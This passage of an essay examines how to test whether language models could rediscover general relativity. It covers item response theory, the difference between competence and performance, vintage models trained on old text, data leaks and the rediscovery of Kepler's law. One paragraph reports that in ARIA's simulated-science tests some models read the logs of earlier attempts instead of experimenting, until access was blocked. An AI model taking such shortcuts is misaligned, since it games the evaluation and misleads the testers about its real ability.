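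The problem is more serious for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two independent forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, so the high correlations don't by themselves show that the models reason in similar ways.

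None of this establishes what fraction of brilliant machines would have a blind spot about gravity. But it makes it very hard to believe that their failures are fully independent, and even a modest chance of a common blind spot keeps the posterior probability of general intelligence above some minimum, however many attempts fail.

Copies can also lose their independence by reading one another's work. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, built a system in which language models investigate simulated worlds with invented laws of nature. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that in early runs the models sometimes looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments, until the testers blocked access. Such sharing is desirable when the copies are meant to resemble a scientific community, but the testers then have to count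 the whole community as one attempt.

### Questions that are too hard

Psychologists who design examinations have long known that a question which nearly everyone fails is a poor way to measure most people. Item response theory, a branch of statistics they developed for this purpose, puts a number on how poor. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply it to language models, using a standard formula for the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

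P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a, called its discrimination, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. The information that the question gives about the test-taker's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P).

More information means a more precise estimate of θ. Information is greatest, at a²/4, when P is one half, and it falls toward zero as the result becomes nearly certain in advance.

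Suppose we measure ability in standard deviations from the human average, so that about two thirds of people lie between −1 and 1. Take a question with a = 1.5 and b = 5, a difficulty that matches the ability of roughly one person in 3.5 million:

| Ability (standard deviations above average) | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | 0.0012 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.024 |
| 4 | 18% | 0.34 |
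| 5 | 50% | 0.56 |

The question gives about 450 times less information about an average person than a question of matched difficulty would. If the average person's chance of answering it is one in a million, as in the first Bayesian example, it gives 250,000 times less. It is still an excellent question for people near the top of the scale.

Hofmann and colleagues used this theory to choose questions for each model based on how well it had done so far. In a simulated training run, the most informative questions in one benchmark went from very easy at the start to very hard at the end. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, their method used a fiftieth as many questions as random selection, but gave steadier scores and better predicted results on a related test. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) uses the same principle and skips questions that a model is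 almost certain to get right or wrong. By this standard, it makes sense to test a machine on general relativity only if it already does well on nearly everything easier.

The formula can't be applied literally to general relativity, however. Hofmann and colleagues estimated the difficulty of their questions from the answers of 102 models. Only one person is known to have found general relativity from the physics of 1911, and nobody can estimate a question's difficulty from a single success when the question was chosen because of that success.

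The formula also puts every question and every test-taker on one scale, which suits people better than machines. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a more flexible version that also places models and questions on a kind of map. If two models have equal overall ability, the one closer to a question is more likely to answer it correctly. Rediscovering general relativity might be much harder or much easier for a language model than the rarity of such discoveries among humans suggests. If it is harder for reasons specific to language models, a failure is even weaker evidence about their other abilities.

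### Equal failures with different causes

We can learn about general intelligence from a failure on the Einstein test only if we have some idea of what caused it. A surgeon, a pocket calculator and a language model would all fail, but for different reasons. The surgeon never studied tensors, the calculator can't represent a theory, and the model might have run out of time.

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system has the capacity to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists put on a puppet show for them, the babies stare longer at an object floating unsupported than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They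 seem to know that things fall but are too clumsy to act on that knowledge.

In Firestone's other example, the failure persisted even without the obvious excuse. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to talk, but their vocal tracts aren't suited to speech, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to talk.

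Some machine failures are like Nim's. Firestone describes experiments in which nine image-recognition networks had to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. They performed at or barely above chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Poor eyesight, unfamiliar labels and a task slanted toward humans couldn't explain the result, so it was reasonable to blame the design of the networks. Nor could the task be called too hard, since ducklings can do a similar one. With the Einstein test, we can't rule out other explanations for a failure, and the task could be called too hard.

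Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They think researchers are quick to suspect that a model's success is hollow but slow to suspect that its failure is, and they call the second mistake auxiliary oversight. It consists in assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something irrelevant to the ability may have caused it. They describe three kinds of irrelevant cause, and each could arise in an Einstein test:

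| Cause | Their example | In an Einstein test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra demands of the task | Models did worse than people on deeply nested sentences, but people had received training and feedback. Given a few examples, models did as well or better. | A model has the right idea but can't write it up as a physics paper |
| Too little computation | An experimental model chose the wrong word to complete a sentence after a few internal steps and the right one after more | A model gets a day for what took Einstein eight years |
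| Interference inside the model | A small network learned a general method for a kind of addition, but memorized answers went on spoiling its results for a while | Thousands of pages about the ether drown out a better idea |

A failure can also be the examiner's fault. The News International reports that physicists, mostly at Yale, reviewed 250 answers by AI models that had been marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real errors of physics. The others were marked wrong because of faulty questions, ambiguous definitions or bad marking. On one test, a leading model's score rose from about 32% to 94%. The two scores aren't comparable, because the second leaves out the discarded questions and allows four tries at each of the rest, but the number of false failures is still alarming. Markers could look up the answers to those questions. In an Einstein test, they might have to recognize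 a correct theory in a form that Einstein never used, like the one Feynman later produced.

The machine's defenders can always think of another excuse, but each excuse of this kind implies a prediction that can be tested. If lack of time caused the failure, more time should bring success, or at least progress. A critic could fairly complain that defenders who offer excuses without testing them are impossible to refute. A defender whose excuses have all failed such tests is in the same position as someone who still believes that the chimpanzee Nim could have learned grammar.

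Firestone also recommends testing people under the machine's constraints. Image-recognition networks confidently label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When he and a colleague gave people the same kind of choice, people tended to agree with the networks more often than chance would predict. The equivalent for the Einstein test would be to give good physicists only a library from 1911, with no colleagues, and see how far they got. That experiment can't be run, because every good physicist alive already knows about general relativity.

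### How to make a failure informative

Testers can learn much more from a failure if they record how far the machine got. General relativity came in stages, and a machine might notice that Newton's gravity conflicts with special relativity, or propose that space is curved, and still never reach the field equations. Suppose a system as good as the best humans would get at least as far as the idea that the metric is the gravitational field in half of its attempts, and a lesser system would in only 5%. One attempt that fell short of that idea would lower our confidence that the system is as good as the best humans from 0.5 to 0.34, whereas one failure to find the complete theory lowered it by only 0.00025.

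ARIA marks its simulated worlds in this way. Each has about five hidden rules, and a model's score depends on how many it finds. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three. The marking is generous, since ARIA counts the best of three runs and doesn't penalize wrong rules, but a score of three out of five is still more informative than "failed". Another advantage over general relativity is that ARIA invented these worlds' laws and keeps them secret, so they can't be in any model's training data.

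Hints can help locate the cause of a failure. Testers could first give the machine only the library, then name the problem, then supply the equivalence principle, then the idea that the metric is the gravitational field. The point at which it begins to succeed shows roughly what it was missing. According to The Decoder, Zahavy accepts that language models can perform ordinary abduction, such as a doctor's choice among known diseases, and denies only that they can invent a cause nobody has yet described. If a model failed even when given Einstein's assumptions, the cause would lie at least partly in deduction or in the conditions of the test, and Zahavy's diagnosis would be incomplete.

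Each hint also makes a success less impressive, and hints are hard to choose fairly because the testers know which facts turned out to matter. For example, if they tell the system that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, it doesn't have to pick out that fact itself.

Testers should also use easier targets, ones that capable people reach about half the time. The formula for information reaches its maximum at that difficulty, and failures there would be some evidence about ordinary general intelligence. Researchers have given such tests to people, so a machine's results can be compared with theirs. If a machine repeatedly failed to make discoveries that most adults make under the same conditions, its failures could not be excused on the grounds that generally intelligent people fail too.

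Finally, testers can vary the conditions one at a time, giving the model more time, more old text, a lasting memory or a different examiner. Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct method is to look inside the model. Researchers who did this with a small network that performed addition found that it was using a general method before its test results fully showed it. This would be much harder with general relativity, since nobody knows what the ability to invent a theory of gravity would look like inside a model.

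### What a pass would show

A pass would tell us far more than a failure, provided that the machine really made the discovery. Suppose again that a system able to match the best humans has one chance in a thousand of finding general relativity in a long attempt, that lesser systems have none, and that our prior is 0.5. But now suppose that either kind of system might also pass because somebody let later knowledge into its training data. The posterior after one pass depends heavily on how likely that is:

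| Chance that a leak produces a pass | Probability that the system can match the best humans |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

A pass would be almost worthless as evidence even if we were 99% sure that there was no leak. Real discoveries of this size are rare, and a leak has to be much less likely than a real discovery for the pass to count. The people who run the test can also leak the answer. If they try several hundred ways of training a model and keep the one whose output looks most like curved spacetime, they have used what they know about the answer, even if every document in the library is older than 1911.

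If contamination is ruled out, a pass would be strong evidence of creative ability in theoretical physics. The machine might have found the theory by a route no human would take, such as trying thousands of equations against Mercury's orbit. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing an ability just because a machine exercises it differently from a person, a bias they call mechanistic chauvinism. They would judge the method by whether it is general and works on new cases. The obvious way to check is to give the same machine another undiscovered theory to find.

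A pass would be weaker evidence of breadth. If a person invented a theory of gravity, we could safely assume that she could also read a map and follow a recipe, because these abilities go together in people. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* discusses the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that we can't make this inference for machines. We don't know which abilities usually go together in them. ARIA's results support him, since GPT-5.5 found every rule in one invented science but missed at least two in each of three others.

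Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, go further and say that a test designed for humans measures only a machine's performance on that test. They quote the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, who say that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". The makers' statement is sensible, but Riemer and Peter's is too strong, because researchers can measure whether success on one task predicts success on another. Hofmann and colleagues did this when they checked scores on one benchmark against scores on a second. Riemer and Peter also worry that developers train their models for the exam, but this worry applies much less to a discovery the model has never read about. If a machine did find general relativity, its maker could establish its breadth in an afternoon by giving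 it ordinary tasks that most adults can do.

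## Models trained only on old text

Since 2025 several people have trained vintage language models, which learn only from text published before a chosen historical date. At least one developer has tried to get such a model to produce relativity, and it mostly failed. How much this failure shows depends on how close the attempt came to a fair test. Benrimoh and colleagues have described what a fair test would involve.

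Under their protocol, developers first hand over the system's design and training method. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen and assembles everything people knew before it. The system can train on this library and consult it during the test. The testers make sure it has no other source of knowledge, then tell it which problems troubled the scientists of the day, which they must do without giving hints. For special relativity, they might ask it to explain how light behaves.

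The system can also request experiments. A team of experts acts as its research assistants and supplies any result that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. If the equipment of the time was not good enough, the system can suggest another approach, which the team must carry out. Experts then check whether the final answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

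The run stops when the system announces that it has succeeded, gives up, or offers a wrong answer that it claims is right. That last rule is too strict, because it would have stopped Einstein in June 1913, when he published the incorrect *Entwurf* theory. Benrimoh and colleagues leave other details to the experts, including the time limit and the number of breakthroughs a system must reproduce. They intend the test to measure transformative science, not general intelligence.

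### Hla's Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, made the most direct attempt in a project called Machina Mirabilis. He trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to rediscover quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity.

Hla first trained it to predict 22 billion tokens of old text (a token is a word or a piece of one), then trained it on more physics. After some practice at answering questions, it went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, lists the exercises. Each presents observations that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, and the model has to work out why. That version scored 0.58 on his physics evaluation, and a later one scored higher.

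One of the exercises is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. A brighter light knocks out more electrons, but only a higher frequency gives each electron more energy. If light is a wave, a brighter light should also give them more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light itself comes in separate packets.

When Hla described the effect to his model, it once replied that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report that draws on a *Nature* article, 张 (2026) considers this close to Einstein's idea. But the reply led to nothing further, and most of the model's attempts failed. It usually imitated the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were connected.

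Even the near miss may have been imitation. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a vast succession of independent pulses in the ether. A model trained on the physics of the 1890s could have applied his phrase to ordinary light. Readers who know about photons will notice such a sentence and overlook the many others that resemble nothing in modern physics.

For general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a physicist can't tell acceleration from gravity. This is a very large hint, which Benrimoh and colleagues would probably disallow because Einstein had to think of it himself. By Zahavy's account, it supplies most of the great jump, yet the model still did not produce the theory. The failure therefore gives little support to Zahavy's diagnosis, because a model that lacked only physical imagination should have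 made real progress once it was given the thought experiment.

*GPT-1905*, by Hla (posting as mhla), describes a second model of the same size, trained on text that runs five years later. He used about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers. The text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. This makes the model a good starting point in principle for the easier version of the Einstein test, but it can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. Einstein's first paper on special relativity fills 31 pages, so the model could not have kept its argument in context long enough to write it.

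### Talkie and its modern twin

In April 2026, *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a much larger vintage model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The training text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and law reports. It ends in 1930 because American copyright has expired on works published through that year.

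The developers of talkie, a language model whose training text ends in 1930, cite Hassabis's question about general relativity as a reason for building models trained only on old text. They suggest testing whether such a model can arrive at inventions made after its cutoff, such as the helicopter or Turing's theoretical computer. The Einstein test wouldn't work on talkie, because its training text could include both theories of relativity, but the way they tested it is a useful example for anyone who wants to run the Einstein test on another model.

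When a vintage model fails, the cause may be its old training text or a limitation of language models in general. To help tell which, Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and the same amount of training computation, but trained on web pages. The twin did better on standard tests on average, but about half of its lead disappeared when they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

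Programming was a harder test, because talkie had never read about digital computers. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few short Python programs and asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 tries at each problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern models did. They improved slowly as they got larger, but their correct answers were all either one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. It wrote the decoding program by copying the example and changing a plus sign to a minus.

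That discovery is only one character long, but the model had to infer that decoding reverses encoding, and it can't have memorized the answer. Tests of this kind also vary widely in difficulty, so researchers can measure gradual improvement at Python as models get larger, whereas every model so far would score zero on general relativity.

### How later knowledge gets in

Developers of vintage models have found it very hard to keep later knowledge out of them. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. 张 reports that the model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly.

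In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, their 7.24-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913, trained mostly on text from the Harvard library. Despite the cutoff, the model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both facts to series that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The library's catalogue dated each series by its first year, so the filter did not remove the later volumes.

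This error could let in the articles that testers most need to exclude from the Einstein test. Scientific journals are long-running series, and many of those that later discussed relativity began in the nineteenth century or earlier. Even a few errors are enough to compromise the test. If a typical book has 100,000 tokens, TypewriterLM's 54 billion tokens would fill about half a million books, and a wrong date on one book in ten thousand would let in about fifty modern ones.

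Later information also leaks in through the people and programs that handle the old text. Librarians add stamps and catalogue notes, and editors add introductions and footnotes. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". Levine and colleagues found that newer transcription programs, which use AI to read scanned pages, are more accurate than older ones but sometimes insert modern facts.

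Developers can also let modern knowledge in after the main training, when they teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues taught talkie with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but also had a current model, Claude, grade its answers and converse with it. After this training, the smaller talkie answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Luo and colleagues point out that Hla taught GPT-1900 to follow instructions by training it on answers that modern language models had written freely. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla notes that the standard version of his base model was also trained on some text from after 1900, and describes a stricter version trained without it.

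Reinforcement learning poses a less obvious risk because it can pass modern physics from the grader to the model. If the grader, whether a person or a program, gives higher marks to answers that sound like modern physics, the model will drift toward light quanta over thousands of rounds, even if nobody shows it the term. To avoid this, the grader would have to reward only what a physicist of 1900 could have recognized as good reasoning, such as consistency and agreement with experiment.

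Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by teaching TypewriterLM to converse using only words from its old sources, plus a short list of common ones such as "the" and "must". For one set of exercises, they used passages from old books as the answers and had their own 1913 model write the questions. They then measured leaks with a quiz about historical events. No model they tested gave both the right year and a correct detail for more than 0.1% of the later events, or a correct detail, with or without the right year, for more than 0.9%.

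Those figures understate how much text from after the cutoff leaked into the training data, because the models also recall little of the earlier text they were trained on. By the stricter standard, TypewriterLM recalled 6% of the events before its cutoff, GPT-1900 about 6%, and talkie 35%. A larger model trained on the same text would recall more of both the earlier text and the leaked text.

Contamination casts much more doubt on a pass than on a failure. Leaked text about relativity would normally help a model rediscover the theory, so leaks can't excuse the failures of Hla's model, though they make its near misses less impressive. Filtering out leaks can also do harm. Levine and colleagues removed documents with a program that looks for anachronistic words and phrases. Such a filter could also remove a genuine paper from 1904 because its ideas were ahead of their time, and a model would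 need papers like that most.

### Small models and poor text

GPT-1900 failed to discover relativity, but it also fails at school science. Luo and colleagues gave several vintage models multiple-choice questions written for schoolchildren, most with four possible answers, so that guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | Newest text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
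| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30% | 22% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 34% | 23% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

These scores are from the models before they were trained to converse, and they may understate what the models can do, partly because the questions use modern wording. Luo and colleagues took a different test, about how everyday situations continue, and rewrote some of its questions in the English of the 1800s, changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth", for example. GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Anyone who gives a vintage model an Einstein test should therefore write the questions in the language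 of the period, although a gain of four percentage points is too small to suggest that rewording would make GPT-1900 capable of physics.

张 takes the attempts with vintage models to show that AI is still some way from a breakthrough like Einstein's. That may be true, but Hla's model is too weak to show it. Nobody on either side of the dispute thinks GPT-1900 is generally intelligent, and the schoolchildren's questions were enough to show that it isn't, so its failure at relativity adds almost nothing. The failure doesn't help the other side either, because the reply about the surgeon needs an example of something that is generally intelligent and fails.

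Size isn't the only reason these models are weak. Qwen3-4B has less than a third as many parameters as talkie but does much better on science questions. Its training data may have included some of the questions, but it was also more than a hundred times as large as talkie's. Alibaba, the Chinese company that developed Qwen3-4B, trained it on about 36 trillion tokens.

The old text also contains many errors, because everything published before 1931 was on paper and programs have had to transcribe it from scans. Levine and colleagues quote a scanned page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which "the" has become "^he" and whole phrases are unreadable. They found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained with the same amount of computation on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.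 These figures are averages over many tests, and the loss may be greater in physics than in most subjects, because one misread symbol can make an equation wrong.

Suitable text is also scarce. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, although the Harvard books include more science. For a third model, Hla made up the shortage with whatever was available, using books from 1900 to 1922 and newspapers from 1900 to 1964. His description, *GPT-1964*, warns that the model is "mostly useless" because it only writes like a newspaper. All these models were also trained mainly on English text, so they miss most of the German physics.

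More text would help, but perhaps not enough. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think would support a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. They planned an intermediate model, at the level of GPT-3, for the summer of 2026. There was little reason to expect GPT-3.5 to invent a theory of gravity, even with modern training text. If their estimate is right, a vintage model built with today's methods would still be too weak for the Einstein test after its developers had used almost all the text they could find, and a 1911 cutoff would leave them with even less text.

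Models can improve through practice as well as reading. Much of the strongest current models' skill in mathematics comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Vintage models have had very little of this. Developers could give them the same kind of practice with exercises from old textbooks, or with computer-generated problems, since new problems in arithmetic or algebra reveal nothing about gravity. They would have to choose the exercises without using their knowledge of general relativity, because a thousand problems about curved surfaces would be a strong hint.

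Even with better vintage models, testers would need a modern twin like talkie's to interpret a failure. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with its twin on ordinary tests and on programming, but they didn't test whether a modern model of that size could make a discovery in physics. If it couldn't, a vintage model's failure would show only that models of this size can't yet make such discoveries. If the modern twin solved a comparable problem and the vintage model failed, the old text would be the likelier cause. The twin can't take the same test because its training text covers relativity, so testers would need another problem of similar difficulty whose answer was in neither model's training text. Finding one may be nearly as hard as training the models.

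### Hiding a discovery from a modern model

The alternative is to use a modern model, with all its abilities, and hide the discovery from it in another way, such as by leaving the solution out of the question. AInstein (2025) reduced machine-learning papers to the problems they set out to solve and asked language models to propose solutions from memory. The models sometimes found the published method or another that looked workable, but their success depended heavily on the framing of the problem. A model that read a paper during training may also be recalling its solution without recognizing the source.

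He-Yueya, Singh and Gao (2026), in *GIANTS*, give a model the earlier papers that a paper built on and have it predict the paper's main idea. They collected about 17,000 such examples from eight fields and trained a small model by rewarding answers that resembled the real idea. Another model, built to predict which of two abstracts would be cited more, ranked the trained model's ideas above the untrained version's 68% of the time.

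The number of citations an idea is likely to receive is a poor measure of whether it is true. The choice of papers also relies heavily on hindsight. The equivalent for general relativity would be to give a model Einstein's 1911 paper on light, together with Ricci and Levi-Civita's paper on the mathematics of curved spaces, and ask what should come next. Einstein needed Grossmann's help to connect those two subjects. A model that succeeded would show that it can combine ideas someone else has picked out, which is a valuable skill but a smaller one than finding the ideas and combining them.

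#### Making a model unlearn a discovery

Developers can also train a finished model to unlearn something by adjusting its parameters until it no longer gives the unwanted answers. Such a model could lose only relativity and keep its modern skill in mathematics and language, so it would be a much stronger candidate than GPT-1900 to rediscover it.

Developers who try to remove only relativity from a model's training text will find it hard to decide what counts. They would have to remove Einstein's papers and the physics textbooks, along with text about black holes, gravitational waves, the expanding universe, and the clock corrections in satellite navigation, and a good deal of science fiction. Some of the mathematics could also hint at the theory, because mathematicians developed the geometry of curved spaces further after 1915 partly for use in general relativity. The model can reconstruct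 the theory if too much of this material remains, but removing too much text damages the abilities the developers want to test.

Testers also can't easily tell whether a model has lost a fact or merely stopped mentioning it. Researchers have often found that a little further training, even on loosely related text, brings supposedly forgotten knowledge back. A model that passed the test might therefore have retained some knowledge of relativity, while one that failed might have had its reasoning damaged by unlearning. Testers could check for damage by giving the model other hard physics and mathematics problems before and after unlearning, but confirming that it no longer knew relativity would be much harder.

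#### Changing the names

A simpler method is to disguise a discovery by changing the names of everything in it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind. An open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters was given two competing explanations of the same evidence and had to identify which one reinterpreted the existing description. For example, Lorentz kept the ether, while Einstein kept Lorentz's formula but changed what it meant.

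Three of the five cases came from the history of science. In addition to relativity, they were dark energy, which competed with dust as an explanation of why distant exploding stars look faint, and quasicrystals, which Linus Pauling insisted were ordinary crystals grown together. The other two were invented. In one condition the model saw the real names. In the other two it saw substitutes, either with or without figures showing how well each explanation fitted the data. It judged each case twelve times in each condition, and guessing would score 50%:

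| Case | Real names | Names changed, figures shown | Names changed, figures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dark energy or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model was usually right with real names and did no better than guessing without them. *Null Controls* presents this as a sign that the model was recalling the cases rather than judging them. That explanation fits quasicrystals well but not the invented cases, which had no history to recall. The model's score on those still fell from 83% to 25% when the names changed. Names convey meaning as well as prompting recall, so a physicist would also find it harder to judge a theory if "mass" and "light" were replaced with arbitrary labels.

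The sample is also very small. Twelve judgments of one case measure how consistent the model is about that case, but they aren't twelve separate pieces of evidence about how it judges theories in general. The task was to choose between two finished explanations, and a model could do this perfectly and still be unable to invent either.

The relativity result is the most useful one for planning an Einstein test. The model got the formula right every time, whatever the variables were called, because it contains 1/√(1 − v²), which anyone who has studied physics would recognize as Lorentz's square root with the speed of light set to 1. General relativity is also hard to disguise. A model given a description of a planet whose orbit drifts by 43 seconds of arc per century will identify the planet as Mercury and the explanation as general relativity. Testers could change the number, but they would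 then be describing a universe in which Einstein's equations might be wrong. Disguise therefore works worst for the most famous discoveries, and relativity may be the most famous.

#### Discoveries newer than the model

Testers don't need to hide a discovery if nobody had made it when the model's training data ended. Developers can then train a model of any size on modern text in every language, and they don't need to make it unlearn anything. Uzunoglu and colleagues used this approach for their materials and DNA sequences. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the later result exactly, which makes marking simple and leaves examiners little room to be lenient.

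This method requires testers to act quickly, before the discovery enters the next model's training data, and to make sure that no early version or conference talk appeared before the cutoff. They also can't choose how big the discovery is, since in most months researchers report thousands of new materials but no new theory of gravity.

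## Easier rediscovery tests given to people and to machines

Psychologists have given people rediscovery tests since the 1980s, using discoveries small enough to make in an afternoon. The results show how often capable people fail and why. Machines have attempted some discoveries of a similar size.

### Two columns of numbers

In 1618 Johannes Kepler discovered his third law, which links a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The ratio D³/P² is the same for every planet.

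Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods, without labeling the columns or saying where the numbers came from, and asked for a law that summarized them. Four people found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. Tape recordings showed participants mostly trying one formula after another, and Qin and Simon saw no creative process in the successful sessions beyond those found in ordinary problem-solving. They concluded that people of ordinary intelligence can rediscover such a law.

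The "ordinary" people in this study were clever enough to do well at a good university, so they weren't typical of the general population. With only 14 of them, the true success rate for that group could be anywhere from about 8% to 58%. Still, most of them failed to find Kepler's third law, which a schoolchild with a calculator can check from Copernicus's own data, as Strassler (2022) points out in *Why Didn't Copernicus Figure Out Kepler's Third Law Decades Earlier?* Astronomers had that data for 75 years before Kepler found the law. Strassler thinks this was partly because they lacked mathematics we now take for granted, and because a calculation we do instantly could take them an hour or a day. Logarithms, which turn Kepler's law into a straight line on a graph, appeared only in 1614.

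### How BACON finds the law

A computer program called BACON had already found the same law. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed it from 1978 onwards to extract laws from tables of numbers. Its main rules are simple. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other. If one rises as the other falls, it multiplies them. If a quantity stays the same in every row, BACON reports a law.

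The table below applies these rules to three planets, with distances in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods in years. Most of the figures come from *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (Wolfram, 2019). Jupiter's distance is the value Heeffer gives in *Models of Scientific Discovery* from the observations of Tycho Brahe, the astronomer whose data Kepler used.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
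|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.202 | 11.863 | 0.439 | 2.281 | 1.000 |

D and P rise together, so BACON divides them to get D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these two to get D³/P², which is the same in every row.

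The first version of BACON had an easier time than this. Its three planets were imaginary, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which its developers had chosen to fit the law exactly. Heeffer points out that another formula fits those rows just as well:

P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5.

Heeffer calls his formula simpler than Kepler's law and suspects that the developers set up BACON's rules to find the answer they wanted. But a formula of this kind has three adjustable numbers, so it can fit almost any three points, whereas Kepler's law has none in these units. A fourth planet at a distance of 16 would distinguish the two formulas, because Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and Heeffer's formula gives 69.

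A later version of BACON worked with realistic figures for six planets, using the angle each one moves through in a day instead of its period. Heeffer thinks it succeeded only because it tolerated large errors, since he expects the Earth's row to give 0.986 and BACON's result was 0.971. But he forgot to square the daily angle. The constant in Kepler's third law is the cube of the distance times the square of the daily angle, which for the Earth is 0.986 squared, or about 0.972. The same version also found forms of Ohm's law, Coulomb's law and the ideal gas law, so its rules were not designed only for Kepler's law.

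### Who chose the columns?

A stronger objection is that BACON started from representations its programmers had built by hand. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, criticize AI programs that do this, and BACON is one of their main examples. They argue that much of human thinking consists in making sense of messy information, a step these programs skip.

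Kepler had to decide for himself that average distance and period were the quantities to compare, and he spent years on other ideas, such as fitting the planets' orbits around nested geometrical solids and matching them to musical intervals. By his own account, he had worked on Brahe's observations for seventeen years. He thought of the right idea on 8 March 1618, but rejected it after a faulty calculation and returned to it only on 15 May. Heeffer believes that Kepler started from proportions he expected God to have used and then checked them against the data, which is the reverse of BACON's method. That is plausible, but Heeffer also says that nobody knows exactly how Kepler got the idea, so he is too confident in ruling out BACON's method altogether.

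The objection is right about BACON, but it also applies to the people in Qin and Simon's experiment, who got the same two kinds of number without labels. Kepler's third law is therefore a rare case in which people and a machine have attempted nearly the same rediscovery. BACON succeeded and ten of the 14 people did not. But nobody would say that a program with a few rules for multiplying and dividing has more general intelligence than a university student. So neither success nor failure at a discovery of this size is good evidence about general intelligence, at least when somebody else has chosen the variables.

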